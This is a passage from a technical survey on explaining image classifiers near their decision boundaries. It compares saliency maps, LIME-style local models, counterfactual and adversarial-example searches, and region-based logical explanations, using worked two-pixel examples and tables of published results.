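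The gradient of a single class score lacks this property. Suppose that the score for "light" is 2b − a and the score for "dark" is 5 − 4a − 2b. Their difference is still 3a + 4b − 5, so the boundary has not moved. Brightening pixel a moves the image further into the "light" region, because it lowers the "dark" score four times as fast as the "light" score. But the saliency map for "light" is now (−1, 2), which makes brightening a appear to count against "light".

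With two classes, using the softmax value instead of the score solves this problem. The gradient of the softmax value p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of D, so it has the right direction. But its length depends strongly on the score gap. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so the map is almost blank deep inside a region.

Baehrens and colleagues discuss a case in which one class lies between two clusters of another and only the horizontal position matters. The middle class's probability is highest at its centre, so the gradient there is zero. The second derivatives still show that the horizontal direction matters, but they don't give it a positive or negative sign, because moving either way leads to the other class. If the probability is flat around the image, the second derivatives are also zero and don't identify the direction.

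### Maps that correspond to no real boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) explains why a saliency map may not be normal to any part of the boundary. Within a polytope, the network computes a single linear formula, and the gradient is normal to the flat surface where that formula equals zero. If that surface lies outside the polytope, the network uses a different formula there, so the surface may not be part of the boundary.

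A network with a single switching unit is enough to show this. Let the score for "light" minus the score for "dark" be

D = b − 0.35 + 3 max(0, a + b − 1.55).

Within the square of valid images, the only boundary is the line b = 0.35, which is 0.25 away from the image (1, 0.6) and does not depend on pixel a. The local linear model at that image instead predicts a boundary 0.08 away that depends on both pixels. This is because the unit is on at (1, 0.6), so the formula simplifies to 3a + 4b − 5, as in the linear classifier, and the gradient is (3, 4). The predicted boundary, 3a + 4b = 5, does not exist because a + b is at most 1.5 everywhere on that line within the square, so the unit is off there and D = b − 0.35.

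Wang and colleagues infer that such mismatches are common, because attacks that recompute the gradient after each step usually beat attacks that take a single step. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's flip-point study also suggests that the gradient becomes less informative with distance from the boundary, since the study's gradient-based estimates of that distance were much less accurate for images farther away.

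### How far the gradient can be from the normal

If the saliency map g changes slowly, it cannot differ much from the normal to a nearby boundary. Suppose that, within a distance δ of the image x, the map differs from g(x) by at most λ times the distance moved. Let x′ be the nearest boundary point, no more than δ away, and let n be the normal there. Wang and colleagues prove that

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

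For example, if λ is 2 and the boundary is 0.1 away, the error is at most 0.2. For a gradient of length 5, this corresponds to an angle of at most 2.3 degrees. If λ stays the same, the error bound shrinks to zero as the image approaches the boundary.

The proof takes n to be the gradient of the network's output at x′. With several classes, this gradient is normal to the boundary only if the output is the difference between the two tied scores. λ can also be very large for a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps at the faces of polytopes. In the single-unit network, the face is 0.035 from the image (1, 0.6), and the gradient jumps by (3, 3) across it, a vector of length 4.24. So λ is at least 4.24/0.035 = 120, and the bound on the error is 30, about seven times the actual error.

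Smoothing makes the gradient vary more slowly. For a network with one ReLU layer, Wang and colleagues derive an approximate bound under which SmoothGrad's map gets closer to the boundary's normal as the noise increases. In a test on 500 images with ResNet-50, more noise also made the maps at an image and at a nearby boundary point more alike. The normal in the bound is that of the smoothed classifier's boundary, which can be in a different place from the original network's.

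SmoothGrad's usual noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 in each colour value, moves a 224×224-pixel image by 39 to 78 in L2, while a standard ResNet-50's boundary is typically within 0.56 of the image. Most of that movement is parallel to the boundary, and the perpendicular part is only about 0.1 to 0.2. SmoothGrad therefore averages gradients over a region that extends far beyond the nearest part of the boundary.

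### A change of sign at the boundary

Now suppose the score for "light" is 3a + 4b − 5 and the score for "dark" is its negative. The images (1, 0.5000005) and (1, 0.4999995) differ by a millionth in one pixel, but the first is "light" and the second is "dark". The saliency map for the predicted class is (3, 4) at the first image and (−3, −4) at the second. Every sign would also reverse with a step of a billionth across the boundary, and every sign reverses between the adjacent image files (255, 127) and (255, 128).

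This looks like a fault if one expects similar inputs to have similar explanations. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, call for "unidirectionality", meaning that a feature's weight keeps its sign across nearby examples. They argue that it makes little sense to advise one loan applicant to raise their salary and a nearly identical applicant to lower it for the same outcome. Their measure, for m explanations of d features, is

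(1/md) Σᵢ |Σⱼ sign(wᵢⱼ)|,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature i in explanation j. It is 1 if every feature keeps its sign and 0 if every feature is positive in half of the explanations and negative in the other half.

For four images, two on each side of the "light"/"dark" boundary, the maps for the predicted class score 0, the worst possible result, while the maps for "light" score 1. The classifier behaves identically in both cases, since brightening either pixel always favours "light" over "dark". The predicted-class maps reverse across the boundary because they switch from showing what supports "light" to showing what supports "dark". This reversal correctly reflects the change of label, so a stability test that penalises it measures which class the map explains as well as the quality of the map.

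Baehrens and colleagues define explanation vectors differently for multiclass and two-class problems. For multiclass problems, they use the gradient of the probability that the label is anything other than the predicted class. This gradient reverses direction at a boundary, though they note that the vectors still vary continuously if their sign is ignored. For two-class problems, they use the gradient of the probability of one fixed class, which does not reverse.

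Naming both classes removes the ambiguity, because "brightening these pixels favours light over dark" is true on both sides of the boundary. Naming only the predicted class can mislead even about which signs change. With the scores 2b − a and 5 − 4a − 2b, the predicted class's map changes from (−1, 2) to (−4, −2) at the boundary, so only the second sign reverses. The map of the score difference stays at (3, 4). With more than two classes, the explanation should also keep the same rival class, because the second-highest class can change while the label stays the same.

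None of these maps shows how close the image is to the boundary. In the linear classifier, the gradient of the difference is (3, 4) at every image, whether the boundary is 0.08 or a millionth away. A reader also needs the boundary distance or a bound on it.

### Explanations that start from the nearest boundary

Wang and colleagues propose two attribution methods that use the decision boundary. Both first search for the adversarial example nearest to the image. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score at that point instead of at the image. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses that point as its baseline, so it averages the gradients between the boundary and the image.

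For the linear classifier and the image (1, 0.6), the baseline is the flip point (0.952, 0.536). The second method, applied to the score difference, gives the weights 3 × 0.048 = 0.144 and 4 × 0.064 = 0.256, which add up to 0.4, the value of 3a + 4b − 5 at the image. If the image moves towards the boundary, the weights shrink in proportion to its distance from the boundary. Their size therefore reflects closeness, but rescaling the map for display hides this.

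The method also does not require choosing a baseline colour. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels no weight, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. For a photograph of a white dog and a black dog that the network labelled "Labrador retriever", the maps with black and white baselines differed on which dog mattered. The boundary-based map highlighted the black dog, and a follow-up experiment supported this.

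Wang and colleagues combined three attacks to find boundary points and kept the closest result. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average L2 distance was 0.55, but the search succeeded for only 72 per cent of the images. For the others, the software returned the last point of a failed search, which need not be near a boundary. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average distance was 2.62 and the success rate was 74 per cent.

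Saliency maps were much closer to their boundary-based versions in robust networks than in standard ones. On ImageNet, the average L2 difference between the two maps was 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for the robust one. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding values were 59.9 and 1.23. The paper concludes that maps of robust networks look clearer because they follow nearby boundaries more closely. Comparing angles would provide stronger evidence, since the L2 difference between two gradients also falls if both become shorter.

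They then compared the maps with ImageNet's bounding boxes, the rectangles people drew around objects. The table shows two of their four measures for 1,500 correctly classified images. The first is the share of positive weight that falls inside the box. The second is the positive share of the total absolute weight inside the box.

| Method | In box, standard | In box, robust | Positive, standard | Positive, robust |
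|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The gradient at the nearest boundary point did no better than the gradient at the image. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that an explanation should combine several pieces of the boundary rather than rely on one. But they suggest that part of the second method's advantage comes from its baseline, which may filter out irrelevant features better than a black image does. For the standard network, SmoothGrad, which does not search for the boundary, put slightly more of its positive weight inside the box.

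Scoring maps by bounding boxes works only if the network uses the object in the box. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a map that correctly highlights the grass scores lower than one that highlights the cow and hides the network's reliance on grass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a narrower problem, that many boxes miss relevant objects or are too large.

Other tests compare the map with the network's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three of them. The first measures how well the weights predict changes in the score when the input changes, the second how far the score falls without the most important features, and the third how much of the score those features preserve on their own. The paper shows that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in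 opposite order, and concludes that evaluators must justify their choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. Near a boundary, a map can predict the effect of tiny changes very well but the effect of removing whole regions badly.

### Neighbourhood width and random samples

A local linear model depends on how large an area it has to fit, especially near a boundary. Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate this with a two-feature example in which only one feature matters and one class lies between two regions of another. LIME's weights were about the same for both kernel widths they tried at a point well inside an outer region, but differed greatly between the widths at two points near the boundaries.

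A simpler version has one feature, x, and a classifier that outputs 1 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise. The input 0.41 is 0.01 from the boundary. The table shows the slope of the best-fitting straight line for samples spread evenly within a distance h of the input.

| h | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 14.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 |

The smallest neighbourhood contains only one label, so the feature seems irrelevant. Slightly larger neighbourhoods contain the left boundary and have steep slopes. The largest also contains the right boundary, where the output falls again. Each slope is correct for its own neighbourhood. For an input arbitrarily close to the left boundary, the slope is about 0.75/h as long as the neighbourhood does not reach the right boundary, so it grows without limit as h shrinks. At x = 0.5 the slope is zero for every h, even though x alone determines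 the label.

The sampling width can also change the sign of a weight. In another example by Dhurandhar and colleagues, the output rises abruptly along one feature and then falls gradually. At a point near the end of the rise, the feature's weight was −0.033 when the samples had a variance of 0.5 and 0.084 when they had a variance of 2.

LIME's samples for an image lie far from that image. Tan and colleagues found that on ImageNet the L2 distance between them was typically about 0.7 times the image's own L2 norm. For a 224×224-pixel photograph with a root-mean-square colour value of 0.5, that distance is about 136, which is as far away as another typical photograph and hundreds of times the distance to a standard network's boundary.

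The kernel width is supposed to compensate by making distant copies count less, but it causes random variation instead. With 20 regions and the default width of 0.25, a copy that has lost half of its regions has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy that has lost one region has a weight of 10⁻⁷, and only about one random copy in 50,000 has lost at most one. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates the calculation and pushes the whole explanation towards zero.

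Two runs with different random seeds, each using over 2,000 copies, typically agreed on only about 11 of their 20 most important regions. (Tan and colleagues report a Jaccard index of about 0.4, the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in either list.) At this width, the linear model also predicted almost none of the variation in the network's output.

Their first remedy draws copies in proportion to their weights. The runs then agreed after 200 to 400 copies, but agreement alone is weak evidence. By their formula, each region has about a one in nine million chance of being replaced at a width of 0.25, so almost every copy would be the unaltered image and the runs would agree without revealing anything about the network. Their second remedy, adding Gaussian noise to the image, needed equally few copies and does not depend on a reference colour.

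LINEX, a method by Dhurandhar and colleagues, instead discards unstable weights. It takes two random samples of the altered copies and fits a model with weights of limited size to each. Under certain assumptions, a feature receives a weight of zero if the two samples give it weights of opposite sign, and otherwise the smaller of the two weights. On CIFAR-10, with copies made by a generative model, LINEX raised unidirectionality from 0.55 to 0.68.

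Near a boundary, though, the unstable features may determine the label. The researchers selected six Fashion-MNIST images that appeared close to class boundaries and replaced the 15 per cent of pixels with the largest weights. This changed all six labels, for example from "sneaker" to "sandal", when the weights came from a LIME variant, but none when they came from LINEX. The researchers consider such cases rare, because across the dataset using LINEX's weights changed more labels than using the variant's.

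### Fitting a model to pairs across the boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits the linear model to the boundary itself. It adds a little noise to the input to create 150 neighbours. From each neighbour, an attack finds a nearby point with a different label, and a second attack goes from that point back to the original label. The two points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then trains a logistic regression to separate the points on one side from those on the other, and the regression's weights estimate the normal to that part of the boundary.

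Khadka and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of network on six tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit, mushrooms and forest cover. They measured fidelity by R², which is 1 if the local model reproduces the network's probabilities exactly and 0 if it does no better than a constant. They measured stability by the Jaccard index between the sets of the five most important features before and after a small change to the input.

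| Method | Fidelity (R²) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE, four versions | 0.83–0.91 | 0.90–0.93 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| LIME with Tan and colleagues' sampling | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A version of ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. The largest improvement was for a network trained on forest cover data, where R² rose from 0.03 with LIME to 0.97 with ABLE. The gain in stability was small on average. The fidelity figures are not strictly comparable, because each method was tested on samples from its own neighbourhood, and a smaller neighbourhood is easier to fit.

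The ABLE paper leaves images to future work, and its tabular results may not carry over to them. Its datasets have at most 54 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. In that many dimensions, a flat surface can almost always separate 300 points, whatever their labels. Many sets of weights would then fit equally well, so the data alone would not determine the explanation. ABLE would need image regions as features instead of single colour values, many more pairs, or additional constraints on the weights.

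### Maps that change while the label stays the same

A map can also change abruptly far from any decision boundary. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, and separately Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, showed that small changes to an image can greatly alter its map without changing its label. A large change in the map is therefore not enough to show that the label has changed.

This happens in the single-unit network. At the image (1, 0.551) the unit is on, and the gradient of the score difference is (3, 4). At (1, 0.549) the unit is off, and the gradient is (0, 1). Pixel a goes from important to irrelevant, although the images differ by only 0.002 and the score difference barely changes, from 0.204 to 0.199. Both images are labeled "light", and both are about 0.2 from the boundary. The map changes because the two images lie on opposite sides of a polytope's face. A test of a map's stability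 should therefore hold the label fixed, or it will mix such jumps with the sign reversal at a boundary.

One remedy is to replace each ReLU with softplus, the function (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βt)), which has a rounded bend instead of a sharp corner. Wang and colleagues restate a theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues that limits how fast the gradient of such a network can change, provided the gradient does not become too short. The limit is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives steadier gradient maps. With β = 10 in the single-unit network, the gradients at the two images are (1.51, 2.51) and (1.49, 2.49).

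However, the steadier map describes a slightly different classifier. At a = 1, softplus moves the boundary from b = 0.35 to about b = 0.32. It also gives considerable weight to pixel a at both images, although the original boundary does not depend on a.

Other remedies train the deployed network differently. Wang and colleagues cite *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) as a way to train networks with more stable maps, and note that some training methods for stable labels also make the maps more stable. The explanation then describes the deployed network rather than a substitute, but it cannot explain the decisions of a network already in use that was trained without these methods.

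## Counterfactual explanations and regions of constant label

An explanation can name an input that receives a different label, or a region in which the label stays the same, rather than give each pixel a weight. Both become difficult for an image almost on the boundary, because the nearest input with another label looks identical to the original and the largest ball of constant label around the image has a radius close to zero.

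### One search problem with two names

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that receives a different label. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. This shows the applicant what would have changed the decision without requiring them to know how the classifier works.

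For an input x and a desired output y′, they look for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the classifier's output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the software raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. An attacker looking for an adversarial example solves almost the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′.

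When the penalty weight λ is large, the penalty acts like the attacker's constraint. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual search and adversarial attack formally equivalent. For a photograph, both can return the same imperceptible change. Wachter and colleagues also call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples still explain little. First, most attacks use distances that favour small changes to many features. Their own distance adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread in the data, and minimising it tends to alter only a few features. Second, they require a counterfactual to come from a "possible world", whereas adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that counterfactuals could not reliably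 explain decisions about images until researchers understood such data better.

### Nameable features or true labels

Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network mislabel an image, and such a change is sparse and visible but explains nothing. Adversarial images have also fooled networks after people printed and photographed them, so they can occur in the real world.

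Browne and Swift argue that whether a counterfactual explains a prediction depends on whether the changed features have meanings that people can name. Wachter and colleagues tested a network that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an exam score and race. When they allowed race to take only its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. This change explains the predictions but also discredits them. Saying that one pixel in an image was not red enough explains nothing, even though the software treats both student records and images as lists of numbers.

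Browne and Swift suggest changing a network's internal features instead of its pixels. In their invented example, the network would have labelled a "building" image "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had output 0.87 instead of 0.32. This works only if the units have clear meanings, and many do not. For example, one unit that researchers examined responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that meaningful features don't distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because researchers have made adversarial examples from tables of meaningful features and apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images. He proposes two other differences. The classifier must mislabel an adversarial example but may label a counterfactual correctly. A counterfactual must also be the closest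 input to the original with a different label, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance of the original.

To support the first difference, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is right about every input that has a correct label. For a picture of a 3, a search can still find a similar picture of a 9, which is a counterfactual. But no adversarial examples exist, because the classifier never makes a mistake. The second difference matters because a more distant input can include irrelevant changes. If a higher income alone would have secured a loan, an alternative with a higher income and a different gender wrongly suggests that gender played a part. (Freiesleben assumes that a closest input always exists. In continuous pixel space it may not, but the nearest flip point can take its place.)

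### An image almost on the boundary

We can test the two accounts on the classifier that labels a two-pixel image (a, b) "light" when 3a + 4b is greater than 5. The image (1, 0.500001) is "light", and its nearest flip point is 0.0000008 away. Reaching that point requires darkening pixel a by 0.00000048 and pixel b by 0.00000064.

Browne and Swift argue that this change explains nothing because nobody can see it or say what it depicts. Even a small change can be informative, since an applicant who learns that one more pound of income would have secured a loan learns where the threshold is. The change to the pixels also carries information, because its direction is perpendicular to the boundary, but in a photograph that direction is spread over as many as 150,528 colour values and seldom corresponds to anything a person could name.

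On Freiesleben's account, whether a counterfactual is also an adversarial example can depend on which image comes first, even though the change is equally invisible in both directions. The classifier labels the adjacent image files (255, 128) and (255, 127) "light" and "dark". Suppose that "light" is the correct label for both. Going from the first file to the second introduces a mistake, so the second file is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. Going from the second to the first corrects the mistake, so the first file is only a counterfactual.

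The true label thus shows whether the classifier has made an error, but not whether a person learns anything from the comparison. Freiesleben adds a separate requirement that a counterfactual explanation be presented in a way people can understand. Near the boundary, whether a counterfactual is useful as an explanation depends mostly on this requirement, which is close to what Browne and Swift ask for. A better measure of distance may not help either. Freiesleben points out that adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure should count them as close.

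### Searching among realistic images

Generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in a collection, can be used to exclude adversarial noise. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) defines counterfactuals and adversarial examples so that they differ in realism. Both must have the target label and lie within a distance δ of the original image, but a counterfactual must have a probability density of at least ε among real images, and an adversarial example a density of at most ε.

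Their method, XAIDIFF, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, the model produces a realistic image in many small steps. At each step, XAIDIFF also moves the image along the gradient of

λ log p(y′ | x̂) − ‖x̂ − x‖₁,

where x̂ is the model's current estimate of the finished image, p is the classifier's probability for the target label, and the last term is the L1 distance to the original. The denoising keeps the image realistic, while the two terms pull it towards the target label and towards the original.

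The researchers tested XAIDIFF on artificial pictures of sports balls, using a soccer-ball classifier, and on celebrity photographs, using a glasses classifier. The table compares XAIDIFF with an attack that follows the classifier's gradient in pixel space. The last column shows how many more bits per colour value the diffusion model uses to encode the new image than the original, so a higher number means a less realistic image. All figures are averages over 16 images.

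| Images | L1 distance per coordinate | Confidence in target label | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, XAIDIFF | 0.7 | 100% | +0.3 |
| Balls, attack | 0.0 | 83.4% | +0.4 |
| Faces, XAIDIFF | 0.6 | 99.5% | −0.4 |
| Faces, attack | 0.1 | 86.5% | +1.1 |

XAIDIFF removed the soccer balls and put glasses on the faces, whereas the attack's changes were invisible. Without the distance term, the new faces were about eight times as far from the originals and looked like other people. The two methods differ clearly in measured realism for faces but barely for balls, where the difference of 0.1 is smaller than the variation among XAIDIFF's own images.

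Near the boundary, an invisible change can meet all three conditions for a counterfactual, including realism, because an image a millionth away from a realistic photograph is normally realistic too. XAIDIFF produces visible changes because it rewards a high probability for the target label, which takes the image well past the boundary. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.7 for one face increased the classifier's confidence in "glasses" from 96.2 to 99.7 per cent. The glasses were hardest to recognise at the lowest setting.

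### Reflecting features across the boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, control how far the search goes past the boundary. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer, which form a vector z. The class scores are linear in z, so in this space the boundary between the original class and the target class is a flat surface, w·z + b = 0. The method treats this surface as a mirror and moves z to

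z_k = z − 2k (w·z + b) w / ‖w‖².

At k = 0.5 the new vector is on the boundary. At k = 1 it is the mirror image of z, and the difference between the two classes' scores has the same size as at z but the opposite sign. The paper's formula omits one division by ‖w‖, so it is correct only if w has length 1. If a and b in the linear example were features instead of pixels, the point (1, 0.6) would reach the boundary at (0.952, 0.536) and its mirror image at (0.904, 0.472), where 3a + 4b − 5 is −0.4 instead of 0.4. When there are more than two classes, a third class can interfere, so the software adjusts the mirror image with a numerical search.

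A generator then turns each z_k into a picture. When the researchers trained the generator to stay close to the original in pixel space, it learned to change the label by adding invisible noise. They instead took the ratio of the new picture's distance from real images of the target class to its distance from the original, and required this ratio to be roughly the same in pixel space as in the feature space.

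The table shows the percentage of pictures with the target label before and after blurring. Blurring should erase adversarial noise, so it tests whether the label depended on such noise. C3LT is an earlier generative method, and PGD is a standard adversarial attack.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-CFE, first picture past the boundary | 100, then 99 | 99, then 99 | 99, then 99 |
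| C3LT | 100, then 79 | 100, then 87 | 99, then 99 |
| PGD | 100, then 74 | 100, then 88 | 99, then 99 |

Mirror-CFE did best on digits and clothing, but the blurring test is not reliable. On blood cells, the ordinary attack did as well as Mirror-CFE. Chowdhury and colleagues also judged by eye that some of Mirror-CFE's first pictures past the boundary were adversarial, including the blood cell example and two of the three clothing examples they show, although such pictures almost always kept their label after blurring. The first pictures of digits showed small but meaningful changes to the strokes, but in the other examples clear changes appeared only as k approached 1.

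For an image very close to the boundary, even the mirror image is of little use. It is equally close to the boundary on the other side, so the two feature vectors nearly coincide. A generator whose output varies continuously will then produce almost the same image for every k from 0 to 1. A visible change would require k greater than 1, which the method excludes to stay close to the original.

### What a generated picture describes

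Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that generative methods use one black box to explain another. If a generator adds a tumour to a healthy brain scan, the tumour's appearance might reflect the classifier's decision boundary or only the generator's training images.

Researchers can check the label by running the classifier on the finished picture. But many different pictures would receive that label, and the generator influences which one appears. The website Machine Learning for Science describes a case in which the picture did show what the classifier had learned. A diffusion-based method altered a photograph to get the label "bee", and the result contained flowers but no bees. Many of the classifier's training images for "bee" had contained flowers, and it had learned to give that label to flowers alone. A generator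 that just drew a typical bee picture would have included a bee. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives another example, in which adding a beard to a face changed the label from "blond" to "non-blond".

A counterfactual gives weaker evidence about the features it leaves unchanged. If a generator cannot produce a beard, its counterfactuals will never show that beards affect the label. Wachter and colleagues similarly argue that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the features the decision depends on.

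In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) note that methods guided by the classifier's gradient still often produce adversarial noise. Their method changes one feature at a time inside a pretrained vision network, and a diffusion model turns the result into a picture. To find out which features a classifier uses, they count only pictures that change its label and in which the intended feature has changed. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, 40 such pictures showed that it relied on a view down a receding railway track. Retraining the classifier with counterfactuals for this feature raised its average accuracy, across groups with and without tracks, from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. This improvement is good evidence that the pictures had revealed a real weakness.

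Kelly and colleagues produce counterfactuals without a generator. For a scan labelled healthy, their software finds the most similar scan labelled diseased. In that second scan, it identifies a minimal set of pixels that still gets the label "diseased" when all the others are masked. It then moves the pixel values inside a small rectangle on the healthy scan step by step towards the values in that set, and tries larger rectangles if the label does not change. The researchers applied this method to 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, and report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods. The altered patch need not look like a tumour. If it looks nothing like one and still changes the label, the classifier has a fault. The rectangles and borrowed pixel values limit which changes the method can find.

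### Why a ball of constant label shrinks

The simplest region of constant label is a ball, which contains all inputs within a distance r of the image. Its radius cannot exceed the boundary distance. For example, if the nearest boundary point is 0.3 away, a ball of radius 0.4 contains every input within 0.1 of that point. These inputs do not all have the same label, because every neighbourhood of a boundary point contains inputs with different labels.

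The argument holds for L2, L-infinity and any other distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. A certified radius therefore never exceeds the boundary distance, and it shrinks to zero as images approach the boundary. Better proof methods can increase the certified radius only up to the boundary distance.

A region that is not a ball can pass close to the boundary on one side and extend far on the others. In the two-pixel example, the "light" images form a triangle with corners at (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (1/3, 1). The image (1, 0.500001) is almost at the first corner, so a ball around it that contains only "light" images must be tiny, but the triangle extends 0.5 upwards and 0.83 along the boundary. The table compares four regions that contain this image.

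| Region | Share of the square | Inputs labelled "light" |
|---|---|---|
| L2 ball with radius 0.0000008 | about 10⁻¹² | all |
| Box: a above 0.9999987, b at least 0.500001 | about 0.0000007 | all |
| Box: a at least 0.95, b at least 0.5 | 0.025 | 96% |
| Triangle: 3a + 4b greater than 5 | 0.167 | all |

The first box extends almost halfway up the square but is very narrow, because even a slight darkening of pixel a can change the label when b is at its minimum. Only the triangle is both large and free of exceptions, because under its rule, a brighter b can make up for a darker a.

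### Anchors and logical explanations

The second box in the table resembles an anchor, a kind of explanation that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018. An anchor is a rule under which the classifier's label stays the same with high probability, such as 95 per cent. For a photograph, the rule fixes certain parts of the image. The software replaces the other parts and estimates the probability from random samples.

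An anchor can be wide even when the image is almost on the boundary, because some of the inputs inside it are allowed to have a different label. In the example, the 4 per cent of the box labelled "dark" forms a thin triangle along the lower edge, and the image is at one corner of that triangle. Close to the image, about 41 per cent of the inputs in the box are "dark", so the rule is much less reliable there than in the box as a whole.

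Logical explanations allow no exceptions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. For the image (1, 0.6), neither pixel's value guarantees the label on its own. If a stays at 1, the image becomes "dark" when b falls below 0.5, and if b stays at 0.6, it becomes "dark" when a falls below 0.867. The explanation must fix both pixels, so it applies only to this image.

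Distance-restricted explanations require the guarantee only for inputs within a distance ε of the image. For the image (1, 0.6) and L-infinity distance, the minimal sets of pixels to fix are:

| ε | Pixels to fix |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | none |
| 0.08 | either a or b |
| 0.12 | b |
| 0.20 | both |

The L-infinity boundary distance of this image is 0.4/7 ≈ 0.057. When ε is below that value, no pixel has to be fixed, and the explanation is a ball of constant label. For the image (1, 0.500001), both pixels must be fixed as soon as ε exceeds 0.0000013, so for any practical ε the explanation is the whole image. But if the boundary near an image depends on only a few pixels, fixing those can be enough, and the others can vary by up to ε.

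### Space explanations

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) allows regions of any shape. It defines a space explanation of a class as a logical formula that is satisfied only by inputs that receive that class. The formula can relate several features, as in 3a + 4b > 5 for features a and b.

Their tool finds such formulas with Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. If two statements A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. In this case, A gives the exact values of an input, and B combines a description of the network with the condition that its label is not the given class. A solver proves the contradiction and extracts an interpolant from the proof. For the image (1, 0.6), A is "a = 1 and b = 0.6" and B is 3a + 4b ≤ 5. Possible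 interpolants include A itself, 3a + 4b ≥ 5.4 and 3a + 4b > 5. All three guarantee the label "light", but the first covers one point and the last covers the whole region.

The researchers tested three small networks. The table shows the results of one version of the method.

| Task | Inputs | Units in the hidden layers | Inequalities and equalities per explanation | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
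| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20, 10 | 46 | 0.3 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10 |

The fourth column equals, to within rounding, the number of hidden units plus the number of rival classes (1, 6 and 9). If the units are ReLUs, this suggests that each explanation requires every unit to keep its current state, on or off, and the predicted class to keep scoring higher than each rival. The region would then lie within a single linear piece of the network. In the MNIST networks of Hanin and Rolnick, such pieces typically ended less than 0.01 from the input.

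Removing unnecessary inequalities enlarges the region. For the heart attack network, an exhaustive search cut the average number of inequalities from 51 to 3.8 but took 17 seconds per explanation. For the MNIST explanations in the table, even a quicker simplification did not finish within the two-hour limit for 50 digits. A reader would therefore face 209 inequalities, each of which may involve hundreds of pixels.

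On the heart attack data, abductive explanations left an average of 38 per cent of the features free to vary. Explanations that give each feature an interval left 79 per cent free, and most versions of the new method left all or nearly all of them free. But the regions often overlapped without either containing the other, so the new explanations were not simply larger.

Labbaf and colleagues also compared how running time grows for their tool and for VeriX, which computes abductive explanations. VeriX runs a separate query for each feature, so its running time rose steeply as they enlarged the digits from 10×10 to 50×50 pixels. Their tool runs only one query, and its running time stayed fairly stable. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, with 50 units each, their tool slowed down more than VeriX did.

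The largest inputs in these tests had 2,500 values, fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. No network had more than 200 hidden units, while a ResNet-50 has millions. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for photographs, were left to future work.

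## Proved limits on what local explanations can tell

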